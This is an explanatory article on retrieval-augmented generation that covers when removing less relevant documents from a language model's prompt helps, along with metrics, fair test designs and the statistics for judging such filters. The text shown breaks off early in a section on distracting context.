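# When removing less relevant documents from a prompt improves a language model's output

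## What a model is given besides the question, and what makes it relevant

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, called the prompt, and writes more text in response. The prompt always contains the task, such as a question. Very often it also contains context, which is other text that a person or another program has added in the hope that it will help, such as paragraphs from an encyclopedia, a company's manuals or last week's news.

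Context usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for documents on the task and puts them in the prompt before the model writes. Searches are imperfect, so only some of these documents contain useful information. Whoever runs the system can pass on everything the search found or first remove the documents that look less relevant, which is called filtering. The question is when filtering brings the model's output closer to its target and when it moves the output further away. The target is whatever the output should match, such as a correct answer, a reference text, a particular person's answers, or the outcome of an event.

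Filtering useless text out of a prompt can make the output worse, because the filter has to predict which text is useless without access to the answer, and it sometimes removes the one document that mattered.

### What the model learned and what it reads

A model has two sources to draw on. One is its parameters, an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, which encode much of what the training text contained. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave RAG its name, called this parametric memory and paired it with a non-parametric memory, a searchable index of Wikipedia outside the model.

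The outside store matters because the parameters stop changing when training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a client's files and a product catalogue may never have been in the training text. Training the model further on such material is possible in principle, but it requires access to the parameters, which many companies do not give, and it can degrade the model's existing abilities. Putting the text in the prompt requires neither that access nor further training.

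A model can complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is" without any documents, because the answer appears many times in its training text. If asked for the extension number of a particular hospital's night desk, it must get it from the documents. Most real tasks fall somewhere between, and the answer draws on both training and the documents in a way that a reader cannot easily separate. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the documents helped.

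### From the question to the prompt

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a fairly ordinary pipeline that shows the steps well.

The collection was a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, about 6 million articles, which was split at the blank lines into 20 million pieces. Each piece counts as a "document", so a document in this field is often just a paragraph. Where the cuts fall matters, because a piece that begins "It has been the capital since 1990" has lost the sentence that identifies "it".

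The program then searches using a text called the query. This may be the user's question word for word, but some systems first have a model rewrite it, because questions are rarely phrased like the documents that answer them.

Cao and colleagues searched for documents with two common methods. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval converts the query and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Word matching misses paraphrases, but it is the safer choice for names, identifiers and code, according to Tang and colleagues. Many systems run both methods and merge the results.

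The search returns a ranked list, and often a second model, a reranker, puts it in a better order. To search 20 million pieces quickly, a system has to compute their embeddings before it sees any query. A reranker can examine the query and a document together, which is more precise but much slower, so it scores only the short list that the search returns.

After ranking the documents, a system selects which ones to keep. The simplest rule is top-k, which keeps the k highest-ranked documents and drops the rest. Cao and colleagues set k at values from 5 to 100. Other systems let the number vary by query and keep only documents that a model judges worth keeping. Both methods are filters, even when they aren't called that. A system that passes on the top 10 of 20 million pieces has already removed nearly everything, so arguments about "whether to filter" are really about how much more to remove.

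Finally, the program joins the remaining documents and the question into one prompt, and the model generates its answer. Developers also choose the order of the documents, and some put the best one at the end, closest to where the answer begins.

In newer systems, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop, which researchers call agentic RAG. The steps are mostly the same, but each round of searching can add more text to the prompt, so the question of what to remove recurs.

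### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at one time, including both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training.

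The four latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* all have context windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which the prompt can fill 922,000. A hundred paragraphs of 75 words each take up about 10,000 tokens, around one percent of such a window, so a pipeline that retrieves paragraphs will seldom have to remove any to make the prompt fit.

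Price may limit how many documents a prompt includes. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles that rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 280,000 tokens therefore costs $5.60, while one of 270,000 costs $2.70. Removing a few documents to get below the threshold cuts the input cost by about half, whether or not the answer improves.

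### Five kinds of document

"Irrelevant" can mean several quite different things. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts context into five classes and illustrates them with the sentence "The capital of Germany is". Each example below is a text that could come before that sentence in the prompt.

| Class | Example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | The answer |
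| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | A wrong answer |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | The same kind of fact about another country |
| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | A sensible statement on an unrelated subject |
| Random | Calculator. | A stray word that makes no statement |

How strongly each class moves a model's answer is a matter of measurement, and the effects differ in direction as well as in size.

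Search results do not always fit these five classes. A paragraph on Germany's rivers is the kind of text a search for "capital of Germany" returns, but it fits none of them. It shares a subject with the question, so it is not irrelevant in the sense of Kukreja and colleagues, who reserve that word for text with no shared entity, relation or topic. It also names no capital, either for Germany or for another country. Both this paragraph and the sentence about France are near-miss documents, meaning they are on the task's topic but lack the needed information. Researchers often call such documents "hard negatives", and they tend to harm a model's output the most.

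A random document, in the broad sense, is any document chosen without regard to the topic, so both "Computers are useful" and "Calculator" count. A distractor is any document that does not help, whether near-miss or random.

A filter that scores relevance will rank the Munich sentence near the top and keep it, because the sentence closely matches the question. Removing it requires judging whether it is true or which source to trust, and a relevance score doesn't measure either.

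### Relevant to the topic, useful for the answer

Search engines had this difficulty long before language models did. Stanford NLP's *Information retrieval system evaluation*, a chapter of a standard textbook, defines a relevant document as one that addresses the user's information need, whether or not it contains the words of the query. Someone who types "python" may want the programming language or a pet. A lecture from the University of Cambridge gives the example of a user who wants to know whether red wine protects against heart attacks better than white. The search finds a speech that matches the query very well but is of no use, because at its *heart* was an *attack* on the wine lobby over red and white wine and drunk driving.

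A document can be on the subject and still not help. Librarians call a document's helpfulness its utility, and *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and utility to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. The documents used to go to a person, who could say whether they were any good, but now they go to a model, and their utility is their effect on the quality of its output.

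*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines a passage as useful to a given model if the model answers better with it than with no evidence. The Berlin sentence is highly relevant, but by this definition it is useless to a model that would have answered "Berlin" without it. The sentence about France might be of some use, since it shows the model what form of answer to give. Utility also depends on the target answer. If the target is what a particular pupil wrote in a geography test, and the pupil wrote "Munich", then the Munich sentence is the useful one.

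Papers on filtering define "relevant" differently. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly counted a document as relevant if it contained the answer, while its own experiments use topical overlap. The sentence about France is irrelevant by the first definition and arguably relevant by the second. So two studies can report opposite effects of "irrelevant documents" and both be right.

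One can avoid the word "relevant" by judging the context as a whole. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The Munich sentence is sufficient context on its own, but the Munich and Berlin sentences together are insufficient because they contradict each other.

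Sufficiency is also a property of a set of documents, so a filter that scores each document separately can leave the set insufficient. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the question is where Bob was born, and the context says that Bob's mother is Alice and, elsewhere, that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Answering the question requires both statements. If they are in separate documents, the one about Alice's children may well score low because it doesn't mention Bob, and if the filter removes it, the other document can't answer the question. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a document's usefulness depends on which others are present. Most methods ignore this because scoring each document separately is much easier.

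### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter has done. Precision is the share of the kept documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the filter kept.

Suppose a search returns 10 documents, of which 4 are relevant, and a filter keeps 5, of which 3 are relevant. Precision is 3/5, or 0.6. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75. With no filter at all, precision would have been 0.4 and recall 1. The filter has bought cleaner context and paid with one relevant document. (Recall here counts only the documents the search returned. If it missed others in the collection, no filter can bring them back.)

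Now suppose that the relevant documents stood at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, and let the cut vary.

| Documents kept | Relevant among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Recall never falls as the cut moves down the list. Precision mostly falls, but it jumps up whenever the next document is relevant, which gives the precision-recall curve the saw-tooth shape that Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes. A perfect ranking would put the four relevant documents on top, and a cut at 4 would then score 1 on both measures. Real rankings contain mistakes, so every real filter trades precision against recall. A better reranker loses less precision for the same recall, while moving the cut only changes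 the balance between the two.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the reader. Stanford NLP observes that web surfers want the first page of results to be relevant, while paralegals will read through many irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one. It is not obvious which of the two a language model resembles, and much of the disagreement about filtering comes from this question. In the small case above, the filter removed four distractors and one relevant document, which was worth doing if the distractors would have hurt the output more than the relevant document would have helped it. Losing that document does no harm if it repeated what the other three relevant ones said, but if only it contained the needed fact, the model has to rely on its training or guess.

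### Three meanings of limited context

People often say that filtering matters more, or less, "when context is limited". The phrase has three meanings, and they call for different decisions.

Sometimes few documents exist. For example, a new product may have only two pages of documentation, or a person may have answered only six survey questions. No other document can then replace one that is removed, so removal is justified only if the document's presence makes the output worse.

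When the window or the budget allows few tokens, dropping one document makes room for another, so it is useful to compare the weakest document in the prompt with the best one outside it. When retrieved documents overflowed a model's window, Cao and colleagues dropped the lowest-ranked ones, one at a time, until the rest fit. Another option is to shorten the documents, and OpenAI suggests summarizing text before sending it.

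It can also mean that the model uses long prompts poorly, even ones that fit easily in its context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. In that case, a document with harmless content can still be worth removing, because the length it adds makes the model worse at using the rest. A million-token window doesn't solve this problem, and may well make it more common by making it easy to include everything.

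## Setting up a fair test of whether removal helps

A fair test runs the same model on the same tasks several times, changes only the documents in the prompt, and compares each output with its target. But removing documents also shortens the prompt, moves the remaining documents and sometimes changes how much the model writes. Any of these can raise or lower a score, so the test has to separate their effects from that of the removed text.

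It is best to choose the measure of closeness before running the test, because a developer who reads the outputs first can usually find some measure on which filtering looks better.

### Measuring closeness to the target

When the correct answer is short and known, most researchers compare the words of the model's output with those of a reference answer. For a question about when the German princes proclaimed their empire, the reference answer might be "January 1871". Researchers usually lowercase both texts, remove punctuation and articles, and then score the output in one of three ways.

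| Output | Exact match | Answer inclusion | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1871 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The princes proclaimed it in January 1871. | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| January 1817 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1871 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Exact match gives 1 only to an output identical to the reference. Answer inclusion gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the output. Word-overlap F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the output. The full sentence has a precision of 2/6 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.5, the same as for the wrong year.

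Exact match and F1 both give lower scores to correct answers written as full sentences. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) tested three models on the same questions about long documents. Grok-4.3 wrote 254 characters per answer on average, and gpt-5-mini wrote 34. With only the source document in the prompt, Grok's exact-match score was 0.248 and gpt-5-mini's was 0.448. A model judge rated them about equally accurate, at 0.744 and 0.763. If removing documents makes a model's answers longer, its exact-match score can fall even when every answer stays correct.

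Inclusion has the opposite weakness, since an output that names three different months may well include the right one and be marked correct. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a looser version that accepts a match in either direction, so a bare "1871" would pass. They also checked that exact match and F1 gave the same sign for every comparison with the unfiltered prompt on two of their benchmarks, an easy precaution that more papers could take.

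The choice of measure can also change the size of an effect. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the near-miss documents in a prompt with less closely matching ones. With this change, a small Qwen model gained 4.5 points on exact match and 9 points on inclusion, with both measures applied to the same outputs.

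For longer targets such as summaries, researchers often use ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-1 as the share of the reference's words that recur in the output, and ROUGE-2 as the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. All three measure recall, so padding an output never lowers them, and the variant that also counts precision is safer. No version accounts for meaning. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, notes that ROUGE gives credit for a predicted year of 2002 where the reference has 2000, because the surrounding words agree, and does not treat "title game" and "championship game" as equivalent.

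Embedding similarity is meant to solve the paraphrase problem. An encoder converts the output and the reference into embeddings, and the score is usually their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, matching each word to its closest counterpart in the other text. The scale depends heavily on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments have an average cosine of 0.924 under one encoder, 0.520 under a second and 0.111 under a third, so a score of 0.92 under the first encoder doesn't show that two texts are related.

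Length also affects the similarity score. Liu and Shu compared 20,000 comments using only the first 10 words of each, then using the first 150, and the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under the first encoder. So if filtering changes the length of the answers, it can change their similarity to the reference without improving them.

These two effects probably explain some scores that barely move. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. All four models had cosine similarities between 99.10 and 99.51 percent, while their ROUGE-1 scores ran from 9 to 20 percent. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models keep the meaning and change the words. I think it's more likely that their encoder, which is of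 the kind Liu and Shu warn about, puts nearly any two texts on one topic above 99 percent. They also used a program that checks whether one text follows from another, and it found neither agreement nor contradiction in 86 to 90 percent of the pairs, which supports this explanation.

 

Similarity scores can also hide plain errors. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, even when one is the right answer to a question and the other is wrong. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into text, fixed outputs that ignored the recording still got a respectable BERTScore.

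Two quick checks show whether a metric is suitable for the test. The first scores each output against the reference for a different question, which gives the score of a useless answer. The second compares prompts that should give clearly different results, such as one with only the right document and one with no documents. If their scores are nearly the same, the metric won't detect the effect of removing a few distractors.

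The last option is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the output and decides whether the output is correct. A judge recognises paraphrases and catches wrong years, but it makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. On average, the judge then reports

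measured accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − specificity).

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, measured accuracy equals 0.6 × true accuracy + 0.3. A true accuracy of 70 percent is then measured as 72 percent, and 80 percent as 78 percent, so a real gain of ten points looks like six. Solving the equation for true accuracy corrects this. Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from answers that people have labelled, and in one of the paper's examples it takes about 200 of these to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points.

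The shrinkage is predictable as long as the judge makes the same errors in every arm of the test. If the judge is more lenient towards long answers and the unfiltered prompt produces longer ones, the test will show a difference that doesn't exist. The human-labelled sample should therefore include answers from each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that a judge needs this calibration whether it grades answers one at a time or picks the better of two.

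### Five arms

Comparing "all documents" with "filtered documents" measures only the net effect of removal. Explaining that effect requires three more arms. The first has no documents. The second has as many documents as the filtered set, drawn at random from the same search results. The third, a length-matched control, replaces the documents the filter removed with unrelated text of the same length.

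| Difference in score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| All documents minus no context | What the retrieved documents contribute |
| Filtered minus all documents | The net effect of removal |
| Filtered minus random selection | What the filter's ranking adds to simply sending fewer documents |
| Length-matched minus all documents | The harm from what the removed documents said |
| Filtered minus length-matched | The harm from the space they took up |

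The net effect of removing documents is the harm their content was doing plus the harm from the space they took up. If most of the harm comes from space, shortening every document might work as well as removing some of them. If most of it comes from content, a reranker that recognises near-miss documents is the better choice.

The no-context baseline identifies questions that the model can answer from training. On those questions, a filter can throw away the only relevant document without any visible loss, so a test made up of them will make aggressive filtering look safe. A team whose real questions are about its own contracts would learn little from such a test.

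The random selection helps show whether a filter looks good only because the task was easy. In the earlier example of 10 documents with 4 relevant ones, a filter kept 5 documents, 3 of them relevant. A random choice of 5 keeps 2 relevant documents on average, so the filter's advantage is one document. If the developer counts a success whenever at least one relevant document survives, the random choice succeeds 98 percent of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at a larger scale. On a collection of newsgroup posts, two standard search methods succeeded more than 99 percent of the time when they returned 100 documents, yet they were hardly more selective than chance. A single random draw can be lucky or unlucky, so it makes sense to average the results of several.

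The test needs a control for prompt length because length alone can hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as inputs grew, even when the models could find everything relevant. Without a length-matched control, a developer may credit the filter's choice of documents for a gain that any shortening would have produced. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which studies prompts with worked examples, recommends a random-text control as standard practice for the same reason. After its analysis subtracted the effect of equally long random text, the results were the opposite of what the theory under test predicted.

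No filler text is perfectly neutral. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of models that read company filings, padded its prompts with accounting and legal prose about unrelated matters, so the filler was at least in the same genre. It also found that the filler alone shifted the models' judgments. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues instead use real passages from far down the search ranking, which read naturally and compete less with the right passage. The filler should have the same number of tokens as the removed documents, and preferably the same number of documents.

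Counting how many prompts the filter shortened is also useful. In one of the benchmarks that Lee, Eo and colleagues used, 262 of the 500 questions came with five documents or fewer. The filter kept up to five, so it could only reorder the documents in those prompts. Its choice of documents raised accuracy by 1.8 points over all 500 questions and by 3.8 points over the 238 that came with more than five documents.

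### Holding the rest still

Models use some parts of a long prompt better than others, so the useful document should stay where it was. In the length-matched arm, the developer can put filler where the removed documents were. In the filtered arm, the useful document unavoidably moves closer to the start or end of the prompt, but the developer can still keep the remaining documents in their original order.

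Many filters change the order of the documents because they sort them by score as they select them. Lee, Eo and colleagues tested selection and sorting separately on a set of Wikipedia questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model both to score the documents and to answer the questions. Accuracy was 32.6 percent without filtering. It rose to 36.2 percent when the model read the five selected documents in their original order, but only to 33.8 percent when it read the same five sorted by score. Sorting removed two thirds of the gain from selection, so a test without the original-order condition would have greatly underestimated the benefit of selection.

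The original order of the documents can make the test unfair. In the benchmark with the small document sets, a correct document came first for 476 of the 500 questions, so taking the first five was an unusually strong baseline. Shuffling the documents lowered that baseline's score by 1.4 points, averaged over five models.

Next, the test should compare the two arms question by question. Some questions are hard for a model whatever the prompt contains, and this variation adds uncertainty to each arm's average. Subtracting the two scores on each question removes most of it, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's illustration, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without requiring extra data.

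Questions that share a source document are partly redundant, but a plain standard error treats them as independent. Miller groups these questions into clusters and computes the standard error from the clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the plain one.

Finally, the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items twice under identical instructions. It rejected 9 items the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Although nothing had changed, the second run corrected three wrong answers and got four wrong that had been right.

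A team can measure this noise by running the unfiltered arm twice and counting the flips, and reduce it by running every prompt several times and averaging each question's scores. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Counting the repeated answers as extra questions makes the result look far more certain than it is.

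Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable next word, unless the product will run that way. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60 percent of the time always gets it right, and one that would be correct 40 percent of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the smallest variance the test can reach.

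### MUDDLE as a model design

MUDDLE, which Luo and colleagues published in August 2026, follows most of these rules and is a good template. It has 270 questions about 85 long PDF documents, such as reports, manuals and academic papers. People wrote the questions and reference answers for an earlier benchmark. Luo and colleagues kept the questions answerable from text and tables, since converting a PDF to plain text loses the charts.

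Each question appears in five conditions: the source document alone, the source with two or four near-miss documents, and the source with two or four random ones. Only the added documents differ between conditions.

Finding good near-miss documents took the most work. Luo and colleagues searched for documents that resembled each source and discarded near-duplicates. They then had a small Claude model try to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, and discarded any candidate that revealed the answer. A second model review and a human check followed. Without such screening, some "distractors" would contain the answer, and the test would understate the harm that real distractors do.

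The random documents are the near-miss documents of other questions. Both arms therefore contain the same kind of document from the same searches, all between 10 and 40 pages long, and differ mainly in whether the topic fits. Prompt lengths were close but not equal. The median prompt with four near-miss documents had about 6 percent more characters than the one with four random documents, and with two documents the gap was 11 percent.

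Three models answered all 270 questions in all five conditions, and a judge model marked the answers. The table gives the share of answers the judge marked correct.

| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Source + 2 near-miss | 0.737 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Source + 2 random | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.726 |
| Source + 4 near-miss | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.682 |
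| Source + 4 random | 0.748 | 0.711 | 0.707 |

Adding four near-miss documents to the source lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, while adding four random documents of about the same length lowered it by 1.5 points. A perfect filter would leave only the source, so removing the near-miss documents would gain 5.6 points, about 1.5 from shortening the prompt and 4.1 from removing misleading content. Across both document counts, the paired difference between near-miss and random documents has a p-value of 0.016, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 16 of 1,000 such tests if the topic made no difference.

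The topic of the added documents barely affected Gemini-3.5-flash. With four documents, it even did slightly better with near-miss documents than with random ones, at 0.726 against 0.711, but that is a difference of four questions out of 270, and there is no reason to think it is more than noise. Grok-4.3 showed no harm from topic with two documents and some with four, where it scored lower than with the source alone (p = 0.026). Since the same removal can clearly help one model and do almost nothing for another, a team should run the test on the model it plans to use.

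The choice of measure mattered here as well. On exact match, gpt-5-mini scored 0.448 with the source alone, 0.448 with four near-miss documents and 0.437 with four random ones, so near-miss documents would have seemed harmless by that measure alone.

The findings are tentative. Each model answered each prompt only once. The 270 questions come from 85 documents, with up to 17 questions on a single one, and the pooled p-value of 0.016 includes each question twice, once at each of two document counts. Luo and colleagues report no adjustment for the shared documents or the repeated questions, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the p-value suggests. They present the penalty as directional, which seems about right.

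Luo and colleagues insert the source at a random but reproducible position, which is the same for all three models. However, the random draw depends on both the question and the condition, so the source can be second in a question's near-miss prompt and fourth in its random one. Anyone copying the design could make it stricter by using one draw per question.

MUDDLE also leaves out the main risk of filtering, which is removing the source document. That document is always present, so MUDDLE measures only the gain from perfect filtering. To judge a real filter, a team needs to test the filter's actual output alongside a perfectly filtered version. The difference in results shows how much the filter's errors hurt performance.

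### Same length, fewer documents

MUDDLE changes the type of document at a roughly constant length, whereas *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) changes the number of documents. It starts from 2,417 questions that each need two to four Wikipedia paragraphs to answer, such as what the average summer temperature is in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Each question comes with the paragraphs needed to answer it, plus enough near-misses from a search to make 20.

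The researchers cut the set of paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the two to four supporting ones. Each time, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages to restore the original number of tokens. The supporting facts stayed in roughly the same place. If length were the only problem, the scores should have stayed the same.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 had F1 scores 5 to 10 percent higher with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the smaller versions of each model. Qwen2's scores barely changed, and were marginally highest with 8 or 10 documents. Levy and colleagues take the main result as a sign that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long prompt.

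It is plausible that the number of documents itself hurts performance, but the design doesn't quite prove it. Replacing 16 stray paragraphs with more text from the supporting pages changes the content as well as the count, and a page about the 1904 Olympics may distract less than paragraphs about sixteen other things. There is a hint of this in another arm. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as the distractors, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose, so the count alone can't be what hurts them.

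Two other conditions in the study are easy to copy. With no documents, all six models had F1 scores between 0.01 and 0.05, so they could not have been answering from memory. With only the supporting paragraphs and no padding, scores ran from 0.19 to 0.61, well above those of any padded version. This second result is the highest score any filter could reach, so a team can use it to judge whether a better filter is worth building.

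The two designs suit different decisions. A team choosing between sending 5 documents and sending 20 needs a test like MUDDLE, because sending fewer documents also shortens its prompts. A team that has fixed its token budget and is choosing between 20 short excerpts and 5 long ones needs a test like Levy and colleagues'.

Passage length can greatly affect whether removal helps. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues kept both the number and the length of passages fixed, and replaced 15 of 19 near-miss passages with distant ones. With 50-word passages, Qwen's exact-match score rose from 22.0 to 26.5, still far below the 51.5 it reached with the right passage alone. With 80-word passages, there was no gain. They suggest that longer passages carry enough context to make the right one easier to recognise. A team that changes how it splits its documents should therefore expect to rerun the test.

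### Twenty-five fixed, fourteen broken

Suppose a team runs 270 questions, first with all documents and then with a filter. The filter corrects 25 wrong answers and makes 14 correct answers wrong.

| | Right with filter | Wrong with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all documents | 175 | 14 |
| Wrong with all documents | 25 | 56 |

Accuracy rises from 189 out of 270 (70.0 percent) to 200 out of 270 (74.1 percent). This gain of 4.1 points is 11 questions, the same as the gap between gpt-5-mini's near-miss and random arms with four documents.

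McNemar's test is the standard way to judge such a result. It uses only the 39 questions whose outcome changed, because the other 231 carry no information about a difference between the prompts. If the filter made no difference on average, each of the 39 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often 39 tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 14. The chance of 25 or more heads is 5.4 percent. The filter could also have done harm, so the test counts the same imbalance in the other direction, which gives a p-value of 0.108. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models of Yiddish, explains the exact version of the test, used here, step by step.

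*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a shortcut for doing the test by hand. The shortcut is to subtract 1 from the difference between the two counts, square the result and divide by the sum of the counts. Here that gives (11 − 1)² / 39, or 2.56. A p-value below 0.05 requires a result above 3.84, and 2.56 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11.

Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to +8.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the team hasn't shown by the usual standard that its filter helps, but it hasn't ruled out a benefit either. The filter may do slight harm or help substantially, and the most likely effect is a gain near the middle of that range. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would have given a standard error of 3.9 points and a wider interval.

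The number of changed answers matters as much as the size of the gain. In experiments by Lee, Eo and colleagues, a gain of only 1.8 points over 500 questions had a p-value of 0.035, because the selection fixed 12 answers and broke just 3. A gain of 3.8 points over 237 questions with a different model had a p-value of 0.136. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the accuracies with and without removal alone, so it is good practice to also publish how many answers were fixed and broken, as Lee, Eo and colleagues do.

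How many questions would settle it? Miller's sample-size formula, for one answer per question, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the true gain, V is the variance of the question-by-question differences, and the two constants stand for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. V is roughly the share of answers that change, 39/270, minus the square of the gain, which makes 0.143. With d at 0.041, the formula gives about 675 questions, two and a half times as many as the team has.

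With a smaller extension, to 400 questions, a filter that truly gains 4.1 points would pass the test little more than half the time. At the same rates, the team would expect about 37 fixes and 21 breaks, which gives a p-value of about 0.05, but that is only the average outcome. If the true gain is 2 points, with the same share of answers changing, the required number of questions rises to about 2,800.

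If the team can't get more questions, it can run each one several times. Some of the 39 changes are surely the kind of noise the Opus 5 retest exposed. If 24 of them were, 12 in each direction, the filter's real effect would be 13 fixes and 2 breaks, for which McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. Averaging over repeated runs brings the results closer to that split. The averaged scores are no longer just right or wrong, so the team should use Miller's paired standard error instead of McNemar's test. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

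Stopping a test as soon as the p-value dips below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, and so does trying several cut-offs and reporting the best. If five useless filters each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. A team that wants to tune its filter can pick the cut-off on one set of questions and test it on another.

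How much evidence a team needs also depends on how the filter affects cost and delay. If the filter makes every request cheaper, an interval from −0.4 to +8.6 may be good enough, because the worst likely loss is small. If the filter is a second model that adds cost and delay, the same result is a poor reason to install it.

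## Which documents do harm, and how to find them

Near-miss documents usually harm a model's output more than random ones, and the most harmful are those that suggest a specific wrong answer. Near-misses do far more harm when the document with the answer is missing from the prompt. In most tests, text on an unrelated subject harms strong models little, but it can seriously harm the output when the model is weak or the task has many steps.

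The evidence for this order built up between 2023 and 2026, and some early results look weaker now than when they came out.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested the simplest case by inserting one sentence that did not change the answer into each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. They added that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. The right answer is $48, but a model prompted in three different ways answered $96, $960 and $192.

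Shi and colleagues varied the inserted sentences to produce 58,052 problems, which they named GSM-IC, and tested models on a sample of 4,000. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the altered ones.

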